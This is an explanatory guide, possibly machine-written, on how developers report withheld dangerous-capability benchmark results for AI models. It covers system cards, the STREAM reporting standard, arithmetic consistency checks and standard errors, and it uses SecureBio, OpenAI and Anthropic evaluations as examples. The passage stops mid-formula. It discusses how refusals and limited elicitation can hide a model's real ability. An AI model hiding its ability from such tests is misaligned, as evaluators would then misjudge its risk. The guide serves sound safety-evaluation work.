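# Reporting statistics for withheld tests of dangerous AI capabilities

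## Withheld tests of dangerous capabilities and what outsiders can check

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help someone cause large-scale harm, such as working out why an experiment with a dangerous virus failed or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model and report the results in a system card, the document they publish alongside it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that the tests are part of the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

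A common type of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (items) with a rule for marking the answers. A run, which some evaluators call an "epoch", is one pass of the model through the whole set. Items may be multiple-choice questions, or open questions that human specialists or another model (an autograder) mark against a rubric. They may also be longer tasks in which the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Developers also use red-teaming, in which people probe the model freely, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

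A developer or evaluator often publishes a benchmark's score but withholds the items, the answers and the record of which items the model got right. The set is then a withheld test set, and the published score is an aggregate-only result. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, so most of the evidence for the score has to come from what the developer publishes with it.

### How a score feeds a decision

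Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two, High and Critical. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI treats the model as High in both biology and chemistry and cybersecurity, but below Critical in cybersecurity. One way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a set of widely used, hardened software projects with a large computing budget. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of them in a standard configuration, which OpenAI gives as a reason for placing it below Critical.

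Some of the biology tests have their own numerical thresholds. In one, the model sees five designed proteins, exactly one of which binds to a target. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. In another, the model competes with a free design program to design DNA sequences. The threshold is an 80% win rate, and GPT-5.5 reached 13.8%.

McCaslin and colleagues call a result "rule out" if it gives high confidence that a model lacks the tested ability at a worrying level, and "rule in" if it gives high confidence that the model has it. One test can rarely provide both kinds of result. Their invented example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real bench work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely cannot help with that work. A model that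 scores above 60% might still be unable to help, so the evaluators need a harder test before they can conclude much.

Rule-out results need more support than rule-in results. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a "lower bound" because better prompting, further training or longer attempts might bring out more ability. A score above the threshold therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a score below it rules the ability out only with an argument that the model's best score would be close to the measured one. On the protein test, the model's 0.4% is a "pass@4" figure, which normally means the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts. Picking a single protein at random would succeed on one attempt in five. The model does not know that only one protein binds, so it may fail by naming several or none. Whatever the cause, a score that far below chance is poor evidence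 of how much biochemistry the model knows.

A developer can also apply the safeguards for a threshold without claiming that the tests proved the model had crossed it. OpenAI says it is "treating" GPT-5.5 as High. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with further training for biology, OpenAI states that the biological and chemical evaluations met the High threshold but not the Critical one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) returns to "treating" for all three models in the next family. Once a developer treats every new model as High, another strong score on a knowledge test changes little, and the developer still has to decide whether the model reaches Critical. That decision depends on rule-out results, so outsiders have the most reason to examine those.

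### Why the items stay secret

The first reason for withholding a test is hazard, since a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, published with its model answer, teaches readers something about how to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a March 2025 brief from an industry body of AI developers, sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers, which are public, shared among trusted experts, and private. It puts private datasets in the private tier, and puts accuracy scores, human baselines, study limitations and one example question with the dangerous details redacted in the public tier. The brief covers both information hazards, where the published facts help an attacker, and attention hazards, where publication only points an attacker to a promising idea. It also reports an argument from some experts that developers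 who claim a model lacks an ability should disclose more than usual, because the claim needs outside review and the details are less dangerous to reveal.

The second reason is contamination. Developers train models on text from the web, so if a test's items and answers appear there, a later model may have been trained on them and will then score higher without being more capable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biosecurity tests and runs them on companies' models, describes in its statement of principles holdout sets that it shares with nobody. It regularly checks whether models do worse on these than on its other test items. It also plants canary strings, unique markers that make leaked files easier to trace. It does not give companies the answers to its private tests, and it reports only summary statistics, so that a developer cannot find the items its model missed and train on them.

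That last rule also disadvantages outside readers, who would want a per-item record or a fine breakdown by topic. The relative importance of the two reasons for secrecy, contamination and hazard, varies by test. SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out overtly hazardous material by design, so fear of contamination probably explains more of the secrecy there. A task on getting orders past DNA-synthesis companies' screening is plainly hazardous. Commercial ownership matters too, since SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property. Evaluators can still publish scores, and SecureBio posts all of its own on a public dashboard covering nine model companies.

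### Four questions about one score

If a system card reports a score of 82.1% on a withheld test, an outsider can ask whether that figure is arithmetically possible, how precise it is, whether it reflects the model's full ability, and whether the test measures the danger the developer says it does. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't help answer the others.

Checking a score's arithmetic requires the least trust in the developer. If every item is marked right or wrong, the score must be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, so the reader needs the item count, the number of runs and the marking rule. Reflection AI, which releases models that anyone can download, reported a score of 82.1% for its Beam model on ten DNA-design tasks, each attempted three times (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Thirty attempts cannot yield 82.1%, because 24 successes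 make 80% and 25 make 83.3%. The report explains that Reflection excluded two attempts that ran out of time, and 23 successes in 28 attempts come to 82.1%. Had Reflection printed only the task count and the score, a careful reader could still have inferred that something was missing. Scores by category allow a further check, because the correct answers in each category must add up to the total.

Precision describes how much a score varies by chance. A different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score, and another run on the same questions might have too. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. A confidence interval uses it to give a range, built so that a stated share of such ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. The numbers of items and runs also affect precision. On a 100-item test of pathogen knowledge, Reflection placed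 Beam first of 13 models, with 61%, but the top five were within one percentage point of each other, which is equivalent to one question.

A model's full ability is harder to judge from outside. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes extra training. The elicitation budget limits that work in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), hours, attempts and staff time. A model that refuses an item usually scores nothing on it, whether or not it knows the answer, so evaluators like to test a helpful-only model, a version without the trained tendency to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the version intended for release refused the DNA-screening task outright, while the helpful-only version set a new record on it. A reader who saw only the first result, without a refusal rate,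 might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

Numbers help least in establishing whether the test measures the danger. An expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same items, gives a point of comparison for the model's score. A category breakdown shows which skills the score came from. Grader agreement, the extent to which independent markers give the same marks, shows whether the rubric measures anything stable. It also bears on precision, because erratic marking adds noise. But a model can beat every specialist at answering questions about laboratory work without it being clear how much it would help someone do that work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its own year, call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found,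 in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many benchmark tasks are no longer useful for distinguishing between models. They also found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter for real risks, so the harder items may still be worth watching.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 eight researchers published STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"), a checklist for this kind of reporting. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Tegan McCaslin worked independently, and the others came from METR, which evaluates AI models, SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and Stanford University. Two were SecureBio staff, so people whose own tests appear in the graded documents helped write the standard. The group started from an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight,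 and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a late draft to grade two real system cards and see whether their grades matched.

STREAM v1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the system card should contain | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in view, any rule-in or rule-out scores, a sample item | Does the test measure the danger? |
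| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Item count, answer format, origin of the answer key, details of human graders or autograder | Is the score possible? How precise is it? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, safeguards active, methods and resource limits | Does it reflect full ability? |
| Model performance | 3 | Summary scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions | How precise is it? |
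| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were, their scores and conditions, or a reason for having none | Does the test measure the danger? |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have overturned them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | How did the score feed the decision? |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests. Six of the nine in the second group concern human or automated grading, which a multiple-choice test does not need, and different baseline criteria apply depending on whether there is a human baseline. For a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, 20 of the 28 criteria apply. None of the criteria requires scores by category.

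Each criterion has a "minimum" level and a "full credit" level. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a standard error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For rule-in and rule-out results, the minimum is a statement of whether the score could be strong evidence either way. Full credit requires the score ranges, a reason for them, and a statement of whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test. A grader awards one point for full compliance, half a point for the minimum, and nothing below that. Graders count only what the system card reports, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears in the benchmark's original paper but not in the card. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent party and publish that party's attestation instead.

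McCaslin and colleagues limit the standard to the quality of reporting, and they warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and earn full marks. A good grade means that a reader has enough information to find the flaws. Reed (2025) has since applied the standard to three system cards, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a broader scheme for all kinds of AI evaluations, with a monitoring tool that already covers 635 benchmarks.

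### A worked case: SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is a real example with enough detail to try these questions on. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions) of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. During that week, the filters that normally block hazardous biology queries were off. The model still had its trained refusals, so it was not a helpful-only model, and what SecureBio could measure depended partly on which tasks the model refused.

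The core of the work was four static tests, meaning plain question-and-answer benchmarks with no tools or multi-step tasks:

- The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, on practical laboratory work with viruses.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with a few groups of viruses that a panel of experts judged especially open to misuse.
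- World Class Biology has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess, marked against lists of points an answer must and must not contain.

SecureBio ran the later checkpoint through each of these at least ten times, on a high reasoning setting. It compared the scores with those of human specialists, many of whom had answered only a subset of the questions. Mueller and Donoughe describe the last three tests as non-public. OpenAI calls the SecureBio virology questions it runs in-house "fully held-out".

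SecureBio also tested the model on agentic tasks. ABC-Bench has three tasks, on designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming a laboratory robot, and the model attempted them over ten runs. ABLE has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow, with at least 20 runs. BioTIER, a separate set of 542 prompts, measures safeguards rather than ability by testing whether a model refuses and answers the prompts it should. Three biologists with PhDs also spent a total of about 22 hours in open conversation with the two checkpoints, but they did not systematically try to break the safeguards.

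OpenAI summarised the findings in its system card and added that the tested checkpoints differ slightly from the model it released. The scores are therefore not strictly those of the model the public used. OpenAI also said that SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the released version. For each static test, SecureBio published an average score with a plus-or-minus figure, a refusal rate and a comparison with the specialists. It described the topics and format of the questions but did not publish the questions themselves.

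## Stating how many items were tested and how they were scored

A percentage is a fraction, and it means little to a reader who knows neither the denominator nor what counted as a correct answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state the number of distinct items the model attempted (50 questions run ten times are still 50 questions) and the format of the answers. For full credit under STREAM, a system card also needs the following wherever it applies:

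- the number of items in the full test, if the model attempted only some of them, and how the developer chose those
- any scoring detail that a reader would not guess, such as unequal weights, or whether "accuracy" means an exact match or a near one
- any change to the test designer's recommended method, with a reason
- for agentic tasks, what counted as success and how the developer checked it.

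A report can state the number of items and the scoring method in a few lines. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4 does most of this for one software test, drawn from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bug reports with known fixes. Anthropic kept the 42 valid tasks estimated to take an engineer more than an hour, scored each attempt with automatic tests, and averaged the results over ten runs. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 tasks, or 39.5%, below the 50% threshold.

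If a model is tested only on the hardest items, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because the model may still manage easier ones, and those may be all that a novice attacker needs. Narrowing a broad test can still improve it, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, if the remaining items are the ones closest to the threat.

An item count can also show that two tests with the same name are different. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 350 virology questions from SecureBio, but the finished Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that OpenAI used an early variant with a slightly different set of questions.

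Excluding refusals leaves a subset of questions that nobody chose. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remainder. The questions it answered may well have been easier than the rest, so the two scores are hardly comparable. SecureBio reports some agentic results both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals excluded. On one of its protein-design tasks, every GPT-5.5 run contained a statement of refusal, so excluding refusals left no runs, even though the model had often continued after refusing and earned marks for what it produced.

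### Tasks and runs in agentic tests

Agentic tasks are slow to build, so evaluators tend to have only a few and run each one many times. Repeated runs show how reliably a model does those particular tasks, but evaluators need more tasks to learn how it would do on others of the same kind.

If a model always succeeds at half of the possible tasks in a field and always fails at the other half, an evaluator who picks three tasks at random has a one-in-four chance of reporting either 100% or 0%, because all three may be tasks the model can do or all three may be tasks it can't. Running each task a hundred times would give the same misleading score. With nine tasks, the chance of reporting 100% or 0% falls to 1 in 256.

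Real agentic tests are about this small. ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design test, gave GPT-5.5 at least 180 attempts, but they were attempts at nine tasks. Anthropic's card has a more extreme case, a single programming task from METR that involves removing near-duplicate lines from a large file. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 runs, or 32.6%. That is a fair estimate for this task, but Anthropic was using the task to rule out a much broader ability, software engineering work that takes a person two to eight hours. (The result was above the 20% threshold, so Anthropic could not rule the ability out and retired the test for that purpose.)

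The number of tasks also limits how precise a score can be. OpenAI acknowledges in the o3 card that its confidence intervals reflect variation between attempts at the same problems, but not all of the variation between problems. Its Cyber Range test had two simulated networks, with 30 trials on one and 16 on the other in each set-up. OpenAI analysed the networks separately, which was sensible with only two.

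McCaslin and colleagues suggest reporting the number of subtasks as a measure of an agentic test's size. This helps, but subtasks that form a chain are not separate items, and a chain of five with one bottleneck is closer to one item than to five. In the harder of OpenAI's two networks, each later milestone depended on the earlier ones. Even with hints, the models got stuck when they had to run their own code on a server, so their results provide little evidence about the later steps.

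### What an item count lets a reader check

The Opus 4 card also includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, written by biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte. If a developer ran a test of this length once and marked each answer right or wrong, only 34 scores would be possible, from 0 to 33 correct, spaced 3.03 percentage points apart. A reported score of 71% would have to be a mistake or reflect something the developer had not mentioned, because 23 correct answers make 69.7% and 24 make 72.7%. Of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, 67 are impossible, so a reader could spot about two-thirds of random misprints. If the developer reported scores to one decimal place, a reader could spot about 97% of them.

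*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses this arithmetic to check averages published in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The reader multiplies a published average by the sample size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, divides by the sample size again and compares the answer with the published average. In one invented example, 52 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 6.28. Multiplying 6.28 by 52 gives 326.56. The nearest whole number is 327, and dividing it by 52 gives 6.29, so the reported average cannot be right.

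The same check can be written as a range for a test score. If a developer reports p% correct from N attempts, the number of correct answers must be a whole number between N(p − h)/100 and N(p + h)/100, where h is half a unit in the last printed digit (0.5 for a whole percentage, 0.05 for one decimal place). A score of 71% from 33 attempts fails the check because no whole number lies between the limits, 23.27 and 23.60.

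Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and found 71 with data they could check in this way, of which 36 contained at least one impossible average. They requested data for the 21 most serious cases, and found a reporting error in all nine cases where they got data or a direct answer. Many of the errors were innocent, such as a misreported sample size or participants dropped from the analysis but not from the count. A failed check is a reason to ask the developer a question, but it seldom proves more than carelessness.

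The check gets weaker as the number of attempts grows. With 100 or more attempts, every whole percentage is possible, and with 1,000 or more, so is every percentage with one decimal place. One run of the 33-item test can't give a score of 71% if each answer is marked right or wrong. Two runs can, since 47 correct out of 66 is 71.2%, and so can one run with half marks, since 23.5 out of 33 is also 71.2%. SecureBio's score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5 on the VCT comes from more than 3,000 attempts, so any figure with one decimal place would have passed.

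Weighting the tasks can make the check impossible. One of Anthropic's internal suites of AI research tasks allows partial success and weights each task by its quality and by how well it covers important research skills. Opus 4 scored 0.355 on this suite, and nobody can check that figure without knowing each task's weight and score.

Readers can also go wrong by guessing the scoring rule. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on smell, in which a critic treated each participant's score as a single rating. Each score was actually an average of two or three ratings, so the correct denominator was two or three times larger, and some of the "impossible" averages were possible. The paper recommends stating any failure conditionally. For a system card, a reader would say that a score is impossible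 *if* the developer marked every item right or wrong and reported the correct number of attempts.

Developers can keep the check useful by reporting counts as well as percentages, as Anthropic did with "15/46". If they run a test several times, they can report the number correct in each run, because ten separate results out of 33 are much easier to check than one average over 330 attempts.

### How the scoring rule can change the finding

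On the VCT, the answer format can affect whether one model appears better than another. Under SecureBio's recommended rule, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct answer and no incorrect one. OpenAI's o3 card used an easier version in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress in virology from o1 to o3. Reed and colleagues compare this with SecureBio's later results under the select-all rule, where o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

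OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But OpenAI did not warn in the card that the easier format might hide a difference. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the single-answer version may level off at roughly 59%. The two comparisons also differ in the question set and in who ran the test, so the format may not explain the whole change. OpenAI was more explicit about another test in the same card, saying that it had turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic.

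A select-all rule also widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. A model that judges 85% of statements correctly gets all five right 44% of the time, while one that judges 81% correctly does so 35% of the time. A four-point gap in judging statements becomes a nine-point gap in the score, so the larger gap doesn't by itself show a larger difference in knowledge.

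Comparing scores across formats can reverse the order of two models. SecureBio used the select-all rule for GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% in April 2026, above the 44% o3 had scored under that rule. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with the 59% o3 got a year earlier in a different format would wrongly rank o3 higher.

Anthropic scored the 33-question weapons test in an unusual way, by comparing the model's answers with those of human experts. It reported that Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 questions, which doesn't mean that the model answered 52% of them correctly. The threshold was 27 questions on which the model "matched or exceeded" expert performance, but the result counts questions that it answered "better than experts". If Anthropic left ties out of the result, ten ties among the other 16 questions would have put the model at the threshold. The difference is probably just loose wording,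 but the card doesn't make this clear. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 18. Anthropic considers the test unreliable because of the human marking.

A pass mark can affect the result as much as the format does. In the file-cleaning task, a run succeeded if it scored at least 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed duplicates and false matches. The median run scored 76.2%. With a pass mark of 75%, at least half of the runs would have succeeded instead of a third.

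The way a developer combines repeated attempts can also change the score. On a set of "creative biology" questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considers the average more faithful here because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. That argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked.

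### Chance levels and ceilings

Each format has a score that a model could get by guessing blindly and a practical maximum that may be below 100%.

| Answer format | Score from blind guessing | What can keep the best score below 100% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from four options | 25% | Errors in the answer key |
| One answer from five options | 20% | Errors in the answer key |
| Every correct statement out of five | About 3% | One error in the key spoils the whole item |
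| Short written answer | Close to 0% | A marking guide that rejects valid answers |
| Agentic task, pass or fail | Usually 0% | Faulty tools, or a task that nobody could complete |

The figure for the select-all format assumes that at least one statement is correct. Five statements then allow 31 possible answers, of which one is right.

A model that knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest will score q + (1 − q)c on average, where c is the chance level. With four options, a model that knows only 20% of the answers would therefore score 40% on average. The formula is rough, since a model can often rule out some options. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice questions may contain patterns that point to the right answer, which can let a model beat chance without knowing the subject. Open questions avoid that problem but require judgement in marking. Some test designers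 have found select-all questions harder than open ones, because a model can make up for thin knowledge with good writing in an open answer.

Ceilings are harder to work out because they depend on errors the test's designers have not found. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on several public biology tests levelled off well below 100%, probably in part because of errors in the tests. Such errors lower the ceiling more in a select-all format, where one mislabelled statement makes the key for the whole question wrong. If 2% of statements are mislabelled and each question has five, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 90%.

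Errors in the answer key matter most for rule-out claims. If they limit the highest possible score to 90% and the developer sets its level of concern at 95%, the developer will report even a model with perfect knowledge as below the threshold. To guard against this, the developer can have independent experts review the answer key, and report how many items they disputed and whether those items stayed in the test. If any were removed, the card should give the item count before and after.

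## Stating the uncertainty of a score

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and 53.2% ± 0.6% on World Class Biology. A test like this has two kinds of chance error. Whether the small ± figures mean that SecureBio has measured the model's knowledge of virology almost exactly depends on which kinds they cover.

A score varies between runs because language models pick their words partly at random. It also depends on which questions the test's writers happened to choose. More runs reduce the first source of error but not the second, which shrinks only with more questions.

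### Standard errors for runs and for items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how the two errors combine. Suppose a test has n items and a model attempts each of them K times. Each item has a long-run success rate x, the share of attempts the model would get right if it kept trying for ever. Two variances then matter:

- B is the variance of x between items. It is large if the model finds some items easy and others impossible.
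- W is the variance of the marks within one item, averaged over all the items. With pass/fail marking, an item contributes x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if the model gets it right half the time and zero if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong.

Averaging K attempts at each item divides the within-item variance by K. Averaging over n items then divides both this variance and the between-item variance by n. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error is the square root of the sum.

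| Chance error | Standard error | How the evaluator computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs on the same items | √(W/(nK)) | Standard deviation of the K run scores, divided by √K |
| From the choice of items | √(B/n) | Square the other two standard errors, subtract, and take the square root |
| Both together | √((B + W/K)/n) | Average each item's marks over the runs, take the standard deviation of the n averages, and divide by √n |

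On a reasonably large test, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

Miller warns against pooling repeated attempts, so ten runs of the VCT's 322 items do not count as 3,220 separate results. Extra runs also bring diminishing returns. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run cuts the combined variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also does not recommend lowering the model's temperature (the randomness in its word choice) to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's examples, this removes W but triples B. It also means the evaluator measures a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

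An outsider can't calculate B or W without the marks for each item, but can work out the largest possible combined standard error. On a pass/fail test, one attempt at a randomly chosen item succeeds with probability p, the true score, so the variance of its result is p(1 − p). B and W add up to that variance. Extra runs can only reduce the contribution of W, so the combined standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/n).

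For GPT-5.5 this gives √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or 2.8 percentage points, on the VCT, and √(0.532 × 0.468/96), or 5.1 points, on World Class Biology. These are upper bounds because they ignore the reduction from averaging over ten runs. The true figure would reach the bound only if the model got the same mark on an item in every run. The bound also holds for tests with partial credit, since marks between 0 and 1 vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same average. But it assumes that the items are independent.

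### What SecureBio's ± sign covers

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 does not define its ± sign, but the ± 0.3% almost certainly leaves out the variation between items. If all 322 VCT items were equally hard for the model, B would be zero, which is the best case for precision. Even then, ten runs would leave a combined standard error of 0.88 points. Reducing it to 0.3 would take more than 60 runs, and SecureBio mentions only "n >= 10".

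It could still be the standard error over the ten runs, the standard deviation of the run scores, or half the width of a 95% interval. Each would imply that the model was consistent to a different degree. If it is the standard error, the scores varied about as much as if the model had an even chance of getting each of 37 of the 322 items right and always got the same mark on the rest. The number of even-chance items falls to about 10 if it is a 95% half-width, and to about 4 if it is a standard deviation. A number as low as 4 is hard to believe for a model that reasons at length, with some randomness, before each answer.

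*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on SecureBio's agentic test, also reports a standard error, marked ±, with each model's average over ten runs. But in the row for human specialists the ± reflects differences between people, and the chart of the same results shows 95% intervals instead. Two models have scores of 1.00 ± 0.00 on the robot-programming task, which means only that they never failed in ten runs.

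If the ± figures are standard errors between runs, a reader can estimate the combined standard error more closely than the upper bound does. For the VCT, W is 0.003² × 3,220, or about 0.03, which leaves about 0.22 for B and gives a combined standard error of 2.6 points. The same calculation for World Class Biology gives 4.8 points, if SecureBio marks those answers pass or fail. Both are only slightly below the upper bounds. The 95% intervals then run from about 47% to 57% on the VCT and from about 44% to 63% on World Class Biology. Readers can't do this calculation for SecureBio's other two static tests, because the assessment gives ± figures for them but no item counts.

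One of the published uncertainties is larger than expected. SecureBio gives GPT-5.2 Pro 63.2% ± 3.8% on World Class Biology, with refusals excluded. Over ten runs of a 96-item test, independent chance errors could not produce a standard error between runs much above 1.7 points. SecureBio may have run that model fewer times or calculated the uncertainty differently, or a fault may have affected whole runs.

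A standard error does not cover changes in how the evaluator runs a test. SecureBio's later report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives that model a score of 68% on World Class Biology, "about nine percentage points" above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio reported 53.2% ± 0.6% in April. The difference of about six points is ten times the ± figure, so chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain it. SecureBio does not give the reason for the difference. It may have tested the released version instead of the April checkpoint, treated refusals differently or changed the set-up.

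Evaluators can prevent most of this guesswork with one sentence. Under the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, which sources of variation it captures and how they calculated it. For the VCT, a full statement might read: "The score was 52.0% on 322 items over 10 runs, with a standard error of 0.3 points between runs, or 2.6 points if the items are treated as a sample."

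### Whether a fixed test is a sample

The two standard errors in that sentence differ by a factor of nearly nine, so the choice between them matters. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) connect that choice to what the evaluator wants to know. They distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do across the wider population of similar questions. Only the standard error for generalized accuracy has to account for the choice of questions.

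There is a reasonable case for treating the test as fixed. The VCT's writers chose its topics on purpose rather than drawing questions at random from a larger pool, and the "population" of all virology questions they might have written is imaginary, assumed for convenience. If they covered each topic in planned proportions, the test may also be more representative than a random draw of the same size, in which case the usual formula overstates the error. Also, some claims are about the test itself. If a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a particular set of tasks, only the variation between runs matters in deciding whether the model has crossed it.

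Readers of a system card mostly want to know whether the model could help someone with laboratory work on viruses, and that person will ask questions other than the 322 on the test. The score is therefore an uncertain guide to how well the model would help, and this uncertainty is harder to calculate because the test questions weren't randomly sampled. They may also be systematically easier or harder than the real work, which no standard error can capture.

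The choice can determine whether one model looks better than another. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% ± 1.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% ± 0.6%. If those are standard errors between runs, the four-point gap is more than three times its standard error, and GPT-5.4 is clearly better on these questions (setting aside the 16% or so that it refused). If the questions are treated as a sample, the standard error of each score is about 5 points and the gap could easily be chance. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

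For a claim about dangerous capability, the combined standard error is the better default, because the claim is about what the model can do outside the test. The standard error for runs alone is still worth publishing. In a NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On questions about tables of data, their results were fairly consistent for each question but varied more from question to question. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, their results for each question were less consistent. In a dangerous-capability test, the second pattern might worry an evaluator more, since someone who can ask again has a better chance of getting a right answer.

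Keller and colleagues also fit statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. Across 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. Evaluators who want a simpler method can use the built-in standard error function in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Miller confirms that the function is correct for independent items.

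### Items that share a source

Test items often come in groups, such as five questions about one experiment or the same task with five different DNA sequences. A model that misunderstands the experiment will probably get all five questions wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions would. The standard error can then exceed √(p(1 − p)/n).

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. The evaluator then adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With equal groups of m items and a correlation of r between items in the same group, the variance increases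 by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. If the VCT's questions came in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3, the combined standard error would rise from 2.6 to about 3.6 points.

A standard error can be much larger when it accounts for items that belong together, such as questions about the same passage. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that this clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger. Outsiders can't tell which case a withheld test resembles, because they can't see which items belong together. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of items.

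This problem is more severe in agentic tests. ABC-Bench has three tasks, each with up to ten variants that use different prompts or sequences. Liu and colleagues sensibly report the tasks separately, because an average over all the variants would provide little more information than three independent observations.

### Small tests and zero successes

The interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few items, the approximation can fail badly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, for which they knew the true success rates. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer items. The bootstrap,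 a popular method that resamples the observed results, was also unreliable.

The failure is easiest to see when a model gets everything wrong. Its score is 0%, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the evaluator had proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, for a score p on n items, has its centre at

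(p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

and extends on either side by

z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n),

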